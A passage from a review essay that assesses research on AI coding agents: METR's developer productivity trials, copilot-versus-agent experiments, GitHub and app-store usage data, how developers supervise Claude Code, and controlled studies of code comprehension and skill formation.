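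This participant draws few conclusions from the individual overruns, because forecasts for tasks without AI were also wrong, some too high and some too low. The account may still help explain why slower work can feel productive. It is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' survey, in which respondents were wary of using agents on existing code.

Developers' reports of large gains are weak evidence of time saved. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt gains of that size. Value can also rise without saving time. Suppose an agent builds a developer a small tool that would have taken her a week to write. If she would never have spent a week on it, the tool is worth something to her, but it hasn't saved her a week.

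### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
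| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. METR (2026) writes of "a speedup of -18%", which could be taken for a slowdown, but it describes the results as "some evidence for speedup". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly calls the returning developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% more time to 18% less. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of announcing that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are compatible with AI saving no time.

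METR itself considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have forbidden AI for about half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

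When developers hold back tasks from an experiment, the results can miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each, with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If she holds back the tenth task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and the experiment shows no saving. Randomly choosing which tasks she does with AI doesn't fix this, because the choice covers only the tasks she submits.

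These numbers come from a participant who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The size of the bias also depends on how researchers average the times. METR's analysis of the first trial used the logarithms of the times, which gives a single long task less weight. With that method, the ten tasks show a saving of about 21%, which also falls to zero if the tenth task is left out.

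Developers may have some sense of where AI helps most, even if they overestimate how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The tasks they held back from the experiment were probably similar to these, or more extreme.

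Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers abandoned the longest of these tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Some said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they used AI. This could bias the result in either direction, because writing fewer tests saves time without making the same work faster.

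Running several agents at once makes it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, spends 40 minutes on something else and then reviews the result for 20 minutes. If she reports an hour, AI looks slower than it was. If she reports 20 minutes, she leaves out any time she lost by switching between tasks.

METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than estimated, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The first conclusion follows from how developers chose their tasks. The second relies partly on conversations with participants, whose impressions had been wrong in the first trial. But the returning developers' results changed a great deal, and the intervals from their two trials overlap only between +2% and +9%.

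Repeating the original trial would now be difficult, and *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, another reanalysis, describes a repeat as unlikely. METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

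### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR tried a different approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026. Everyone worked on the same task, and nobody had to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4).

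The pilot shows how much faster people worked with the newer model than with the older one, but because nobody worked without AI, it cannot show how much either model changed their normal speed. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their normal speed, Fable 5 would make them about 1.4 times as fast. The pilot's results are consistent with both cases, and Becker and colleagues' 2025 trial cannot help decide between them because it tested much older models on different work.

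The eight hours also included only active human time, so a model that works alone for longer while the person does something else can look faster by this measure than by the clock. This measure makes sense if the person can use that time, but not if somebody is waiting for the result.

The task suits AI better than much programming does, because participants could judge each attempt by timing the script, and an agent can try many changes to reduce that time. The payment developer has no such measure for deciding whether her new module should depend on the customer database. A newer model might move the forty files to the module 1.8 times as fast, but her conversation with accounting about wholesale contracts might take just as long.

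### A copilot against an agent

None of METR's experiments compared guiding with delegating. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, in which 20 students used both a copilot and an agent in April and May 2025. The paper uses the term "copilot" for a tool that suggests code and answers questions while the developer directs the work. The copilot was GitHub Copilot, which all the students already used regularly. The agent was OpenHands, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the students had used an agent before. Three of the four researchers work for All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

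Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, to do two tasks of the same type. Some collected and analysed data from the web, some added features to existing projects, and others fixed bugs in them. The researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve on its own, so the students could not expect to succeed by just handing them to the agent.

| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
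| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

With 20 students, the percentages correspond to twelve correct solutions with the agent and five with the copilot, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The times are less certain because they cover only these successful attempts, and the few students who succeeded with the copilot may have been unusually good or had easier tasks.

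The agent halved the user's time but not the total time. Chen and colleagues counted the whole session as the user's time with the copilot. With the agent, they counted only the time between the agent finishing its work and responding to the next message, when the student was reading the output and writing a new request. They did not count time spent watching the agent work. A developer who watches closely enough to interrupt it would therefore spend about 28 minutes, slightly more than with the copilot. To save half her time, she has to do something else while the agent works, and then she may notice a bad design decision only in the finished code. Several students did nothing useful while the agent worked, and one described "just kind of sitting there".

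Much of the agent's advantage came from handling chores. Students using the copilot had to install the right version of Python and the packages each project needed, which took one student about eight of the 40 minutes. The agent did this itself, and also ran and debugged the code. A developer can hand over such chores and still make every design decision. She can also guide the agent closely, as the payment developer does when she has it convert three files at a time.

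The copilot sessions were not a good example of guiding either. With both tools, students typically pasted the task description into the chat and let the AI write the first version. They were more involved with the copilot because they had to run the code, find the errors and decide what to do about them, but they did not necessarily choose the design. The experiment therefore compares two degrees of involvement, using tools that also differ in what they can do. A cleaner test would give everyone the same agent and randomly assign half to guide it and half to delegate to it.

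A correct solution in Chen and colleagues' experiment might not be one that a project would accept. Four of the six tasks were based on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 analysis of other SWE-bench solutions, written by recent agents. All of them passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would not have merged about half. The students in the experiment never had to get their code through review or extend it later, so the measured times leave out much of the extra work that weak control causes.

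The students said using the agent took less mental effort and let them do things they could not have done before. But 55% said they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and may shrink as people get used to agents. It is also based on how well students felt they understood the code, while later experiments have tested understanding directly.

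The students' messages and comments show that they had trouble following the agent's changes. One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. With the copilot, students saw the code in smaller pieces and ran it themselves. One said that Copilot's bad code and the errors it caused helped them understand the changes. The agent fixed many of its own errors, so its users did less of that work and had fewer chances to learn from it.

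## Usage data on code written and software released

METR's trials timed at most a few dozen developers on tasks that mostly took hours. Usage records cover many more people over many months and can show what happens to the extra code. But developers outside an experiment aren't randomly assigned to use agents, so these records are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. They combined data on public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot.

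### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

To estimate what adopters would have done without the tool, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools. Candidates had to have opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, or in the same week for some tools. From these, they chose the developer whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

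They required the match to be active at that time because developers often adopt a tool when they are busy. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and those who really didn't use it may have been less active anyway.

They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 (2.5 times as many), while the match goes from 4 to 5 (1.25 times as many). The effect is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, or +125%. Activity jumps right after adoption, when people try out the tool, so the main results describe weeks 21 to 30.

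| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times | +4% |
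| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times | +12% |

Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, is included for comparison. The columns for the two kinds of agent do not compare guiding an agent with delegating to it, because Demirer and colleagues identified Claude Code users by a CLAUDE.md file and counted them under interactive agents, although some surely let Claude Code work alone.

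The gains shrink at almost every step from lines of code to releases. Developers who adopted interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines, but the projects they worked on had only 20% more releases.

The figures for all three generations together are sums of the separate effects, which for lines of code gives 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 = 17.3. Demirer and colleagues estimated the autocomplete effect from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent effects from people who adopted agents in 2025, so they did not observe a typical developer whose output grew 17-fold.

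The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The largest gains came from developers who had done little before. In a separate analysis of interactive agents, the top 10% of developers by lines changed before adoption changed about 3% fewer lines afterward, while the top 10% by commits made 12% more commits. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI did not speed up experienced developers.

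### Other explanations for the gains

Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, but a developer may adopt an agent because she is about to start a big project, in which case she would have written more code even without it. To see how large this bias might be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker and found that commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Even if that entire rise was bias, interactive agents would still account for a rise of about 86%.

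The same reasoning gives weaker support to the estimates for releases. Developers had 12% more releases after adopting Docker, 10% more after adopting autocomplete, and 20% more after adopting interactive agents. Some of the Docker increase is probably real, because Docker makes software easier to release. But if all of it were bias, autocomplete would have added no releases and interactive agents only about 8%.

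The number of releases is also a crude measure. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks had at least one release. A project that already released every week could therefore show no increase, even if each release now contained three times as many features. Developers without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption also drop out of the analysis, which left only 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code adopters.

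Several checks support the results for commits. Field experiments had estimated the effect of autocomplete at about 26%, not far from the 36% found here. The number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller commits. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, which suggests that the tool did make a difference. None of this measures the quality of the added code, which the repository studies examined.

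Public data also miss many users. Microsoft's records show that only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent in November 2025 did so publicly. Public projects accounted for 73% of that group's use of the agent. The results provide little information about developers who work only on a company's private code.

### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

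Use of new software did not rise, however. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps, even good ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. The stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves and personal tools like Willison's, which can be useful even with a single user.

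### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input limits the output. Code passes through the stages in the table, from lines to releases. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with their own work, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions.

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, determines how much of a gain reaches the next stage. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, no amount of one input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity at 0.25 by fitting the model to the autocomplete results, which they used because autocomplete helps only with writing lines.

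A single stage with equal weights illustrates what this means:

output = (0.5·X^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

Here X is the AI's input and H is human work. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling X reduces X^-3 to 1/8, so the bracket becomes 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 and output rises by 21%, to 1.21. If X grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(-1/3) = 1.26, a gain of only 26%.

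The fitted model gives a weight of 0.75 to the previous stage's output and 0.25 to human work, so more of a gain gets through each stage, but the gain still shrinks over the five stages from lines to releases. Starting from the 228% increase in lines with autocomplete, the model gives increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These are close to the measured values, except for pull requests.

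With these weights, even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9.5%. Interactive agents increased releases by 20%, so if the model is right, the agents must also help with later stages. This is plausible, because an agent can summarise a change and point out what a reviewer should look at.

The value of 0.25 is more an illustration than a measurement. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five results and assumed that neither varies by stage. They also held human work constant, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Docker's gains shrink from one stage to the next about as steeply as autocomplete's, so some of the decline may come from how outcomes are counted.

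### Pressure to review less

If human work is the scarce input, it becomes more valuable as agents produce more. In the equal-weights example, 10% more human work raises output by 4.5% when X is 1, but by 8.7% when X is 2. A team with capable agents therefore gains a lot from more review time, or from reviewing more code per hour. Experienced reviewers are expensive and take years to train, so the easiest way to review more code is to read it less carefully.

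The model treats AI output that nobody has reviewed as worthless, so it leaves out the temptation to merge code without reading it. On GitHub, a developer can merge a pull request unread, and it counts the same in the data as one that was carefully reviewed. An hour of review also covers more code if agents write code that is easier to check or if reviewers skim. If releases start to catch up with pull requests in later data, the reason could therefore be better agents or less control by developers.

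Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent on review. The missing human work could also be testing, deciding what to build or, in the payment example, asking accounting about the wholesale contracts. But review was the bottleneck at OpenAI, where Lopopolo's team responded by making it optional.

Better models may not relieve the pressure on developers, who seem to respond by handing over more work, and harder work, which leaves them with more to review. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Suproteem Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi in which developers sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week after two better models came out in late 2025. The increase was greatest for complex tasks. Sarkar also studied the adoption of Cursor's agent in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026). Demirer and colleagues put the productivity gains found there and in Chen and colleagues' experiment at 35–40%,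 much less than the doubling of commits in their own data.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of Claude Code use, which show how people supervise the agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Over three months, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

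Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something needs their attention. This could well be better supervision, because a person who approves every file read has little attention left for the design, and the operators Bainbridge described could not concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happened. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, saying that users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

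The interruption rate cannot settle this, partly because it counts interruptions per turn, and turns can vary in length. Suppose a new user's turns last two minutes and an experienced user's last four. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns would then step in once every 40 minutes of agent work. An experienced user who interrupts 9% would step in about once every 44 minutes, which is slightly less often despite the higher rate per turn.

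New users also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the agent asks for permission. Users who have turned off these requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Part of the increase in interruptions may therefore be objections that users would earlier have made by refusing permission. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. And people who were unhappy with the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session.

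An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but a run without one could mean either that she followed every step and agreed or that she wasn't watching. If the payment developer stops the agent when it starts to query the customer database but misses the three deleted loops a minute later, the log records only the interruption.

The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This can help the developer keep control of the design if the agent asks about the right things. But it would ask about the wholesale rounding only if it noticed that the three files differed and that the difference might matter.

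Developers who approve every action by hand may not check each one carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user might approve the same share. But Anthropic suspects that approval becomes a habit, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, many developers admitted to approving some kinds of action without looking closely.

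When Anthropic collected the earlier data, users had to approve actions by hand unless they changed the settings, so Anthropic could interpret automatic approval partly as a sign of trust. Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions, the default on most plans, so automatic approval may now mean only that the user kept the default.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic also stands to gain from longer runs. If Demirer and colleagues are right, a 25% increase in pull requests would lead to a much smaller increase in releases.

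A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, suggests that the user's knowledge matters even when the agent does most of the work. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to research on AI agents, novices reached a verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. The groups may have attempted different tasks, but the gap is consistent with people needing some expertise to direct an agent and notice its mistakes.

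### What developers write to the AI

Developers' messages show more about what they were trying to control. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with 74,998 messages from 899 developers. These developers had used a tool to save their chats as files and stored them in public repositories. Nobody had given them tasks or watched them work. A language model sorted the messages by purpose, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two researchers.

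| Purpose of the message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Change existing or unfinished code | 24.8% |
| Report a failure | 24.0% |
| Ask how the project works | 8.2% |
| Plan or ask for advice, for example on architecture | 7.8% |
| Correct the AI when it misunderstood the request | 7.2% |
| Set limits on what the AI may do | 6.1% |
| Request something new | 5.9% |
| Ask the AI to check code or its behaviour | 4.0% |

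Some messages had more than one purpose, and the table leaves out several kinds, such as requests to run commands. Developers asked for changes about four times as often as for something new. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify what they want bit by bit instead of describing the whole task at the start.

Working in small steps does not always mean guiding the AI, because a developer can do it without making any design decisions. One message in the collection reads, in full, "Nope, still gray." Its author was evidently checking the screen and may never have looked at the code, as in vibe coding. Other developers clearly set limits, for example by telling the AI to analyse the code without modifying it, or to stop and ask if it encountered an error. Some left the decision to the AI by writing "you decide".

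When something broke, developers more often described the symptom (14.8% of messages) than pasted an error log (8.8%), and they usually left the AI to find the cause. Most of their questions about the project were about what the program did, such as how it calculated an icon's position on a map. Few were about what a particular piece of code did. If the payment developer asked a question about the program's behavior, she could learn that the new module rounds once per order. She would be less likely to discover that it depends on the customer database, because the program behaves the same with or without that dependency.

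The 4% in the last row counts only requests for the AI to do the checking, so it doesn't show how much checking developers did themselves. A developer who reads the whole diff and runs the tests herself sends no message, so her record can look the same as that of someone who reviewed nothing.

The sample also leans towards work where control matters least. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and half had been active on four days or fewer. Tang and colleagues left out command-line agents such as Claude Code because their logs mix users' messages with tool output, so their study and Anthropic's cover different ways of working.

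Neither set of records includes the faults that developers overlooked, so nobody can calculate what share they caught. Researchers could measure this by planting a known fault, such as the lost wholesale rounding, in some of an agent's runs and counting how many users stop the agent or reject the result. If experienced users caught more of these faults while approving fewer actions by hand, that would be good evidence that they supervise better.

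## Controlled experiments on understanding and skill

The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment felt that they understood an agent's code less well than a copilot's. Other researchers have measured understanding directly by asking people questions about code, or having them look for errors in it or extend it without AI.

These tests can measure three things. Comprehension means understanding a particular piece of code, as when the payment developer can say how her new module rounds tax. Skill formation means acquiring an ability, as when a colleague who has never handled payments learns to write such a module. Skill retention means keeping an ability, as when a developer can still write payment code by hand after two years of delegating it.

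### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once, such as waiting for data while running other code. More than half had programmed for at least seven years, so most were new to Trio but not to programming.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone had written instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

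Participants with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

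The gap was largest on debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors came from misusing Trio. They had to learn how Trio works to fix these. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the gap. This explanation would fit Bainbridge's account of how plant operators learn, but the experiment did not test it separately.

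In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users learned less in an hour than the other participants about a library that their jobs did not require, but they did not lose a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. This gave the AI users a good reason to let the assistant do the work, and developers with a deadline have a similar one.

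Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
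| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as participants without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who were more curious, or already knew more about this kind of programming, may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway. Participants who retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but did not score higher.

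### Understanding a website that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension in an experiment with an agent. Fifty-four computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed them each diff. The other half wrote the website themselves, with help from a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore compares reviewing code with writing it, when both groups have some help from AI.

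Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone 12 questions about their own code, which they had not announced beforehand:

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
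| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

All the differences except the one in the last row are statistically significant. Students with the agent recognised their own code only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This may not matter much, since people remember what they typed and an agent can find any function in seconds. Their weaker knowledge of what the code is for is more worrying, because a reviewer needs it to judge a change. However, students with the agent were just as good at predicting the effects of a change. They may have understood how the website behaved without knowing the code behind it, or these questions may have been too easy.

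Everyone then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own website: a new way to win, colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. This time all the students had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well (p = 0.712), even though the students who had used the agent started with better websites and the scoring favoured them. For example, if players could not place symbols on a student's first website, the student automatically failed the check on the symbols' colours.

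Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split the agent's effect on the extension score into parts. In percentage points, these are:

better starting code (+17.7) + lower comprehension (−20.4) + everything else (+6.5) = +3.8

The effects of starting code and comprehension are statistically significant, but the remaining effect is not. Without better starting code, the small lead becomes a deficit of about 14 points. Balepur and colleagues report the same reversal when they adjust for the quality of the first websites.

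But the agent wrote better code, and a developer who uses one gets that benefit along with the loss of comprehension. In this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the students with the agent were no worse at extending their websites. The size of each effect is uncertain because the experiment did not randomly assign how well students understood their code. Those who understood it better may have been better at extending it for other reasons, although the analysis controls for their scores on an earlier programming test.

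That earlier test also predicted which students would build a good website with the chatbot. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good one, but students with higher test scores still understood their code better. The quality of the websites built with the agent therefore did not show who could explain the code.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues compared code that participants wrote themselves with generated code and with code they had never seen. The 35 students, academics and professional developers each received three small Java tasks, including an invoice calculator that treats types of customer differently. They solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. They did not know that a comprehension test would follow.

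After a participant's two solutions passed a test suite, the experimenter planted four errors in each and five in a prepared solution to the remaining task. An error might be a reversed condition or a number changed by one.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found (model estimate) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

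Oertel and colleagues summarise this as participants taking 20% less time and finding 11% more errors in self-written code than in generated code. These figures compare plain averages, and they did not test either difference for significance on its own. The 11% relative increase amounts to about a third of one error out of four. They did test the time per error found, which was 21.7% lower for self-written code. That difference is only just significant (p = 0.043), while the difference between generated and unseen code is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

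Prompting a chat model and fitting its answer into a program therefore builds some understanding. The model could not solve one of the three tasks on its first attempt, which probably made participants look at the code more closely. A developer who merges an autonomous agent's work after reading a summary has worked with the code less, so her understanding of it may be closer to what she would have of code she had never seen. The experiment did not include agents, so it did not test this.

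With the chat model, participants spent about 10 minutes less on programming and 30 seconds more on searching for errors. At that rate, a developer would have to search the same code about 20 times to lose the time she had saved. But she would also miss more errors, and a single missed error in payment code can take far more than 10 minutes to deal with.

Participants did not use the time they saved for extra checks. Screen recordings show that they tested about as much with the chat model as without it. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described stopping as soon as the tests passed.

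The experiment measured memory as well as comprehension. When participants found an error in code they had written, they said they remembered the original code 59% of the time, compared with 34% for generated code. They looked for the errors in the same session, so the results do not show what happens months later, when people have also forgotten much of the code they wrote.

Developers misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial, but people seem to judge their understanding better. In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher tended to do better on the tests. But more than half of the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment rated their understanding of generated code the same as that of code they had written themselves, so many of them did not notice a difference.

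### Larger and smaller losses

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, do one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it. Participants also answered questions that a language model wrote about their code, and the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for the task, experience and other factors, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. The professionals' results went in the same direction.

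The loss was greatest in the task where AI helped most, which asked master's students to write a test suite. They answered an average of 93% of questions correctly after working without AI, but 55% after using it. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A loss in testing still matters because developers say in surveys that they give agents more autonomy in testing than in design, and a developer who doesn't know what her tests check cannot tell how much it means when an agent's change passes them.

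Two smaller experiments found hardly any difference in comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar web application by hand and then another with GitHub Copilot. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. On questions about the codebase, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

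This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm. With only 15 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have raised their scores, though tiredness may have lowered them. Most of the questions were about existing code, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked students about code that they or their agents had just produced.

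AI can also help developers understand existing code if they use it for that purpose. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what developers say AI has made possible for them, some describe understanding an unfamiliar codebase within hours. Most of Qiao and colleagues' students instead used Copilot to write code, and ten of the 15 said it had not helped them understand the application.

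Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application, a larger task that required changes to at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT and ten could not. The two groups' average comprehension scores were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.62 out of 1. Everyone then had to add a login function without AI or web search. Only three students succeeded, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group.

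Alakmeh and colleagues argue that such averages hide differences between people. They classify eight students as "AI-steered" because they relied on AI to understand the program or plan the change, or seemed lost without it. Four of the five who had ChatGPT completed the registration task, but none of the eight completed anything without AI, and their average comprehension score was 0.36. However, the researchers used the comprehension results to sort students into types, so this group's low scores partly reflect how the group was defined.

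Ten students understood the program well, with an average score of 0.76, and planned their changes themselves. None finished the login task without help, although one came close. They often got stuck on details of the programming tools. Understanding a program is therefore not always enough to take over from an AI, especially for people with little practice writing that kind of code.

AI may also let people finish work that they do not understand well enough to do by hand. *ChatGPT* (2026) studied ten developers who changed unfamiliar code. Among those with medium comprehension scores, all three who worked without AI failed the task, while two who had AI succeeded. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the pattern in the larger experiments.

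### Habits that go with better understanding

Several of these studies looked at what people with better understanding did differently. In Qiao and colleagues' Copilot sessions, the eight students with the highest comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking at it about 11 times on average, while the other seven did so about twice. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. Oertel and colleagues found that people who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code were slower to find errors.

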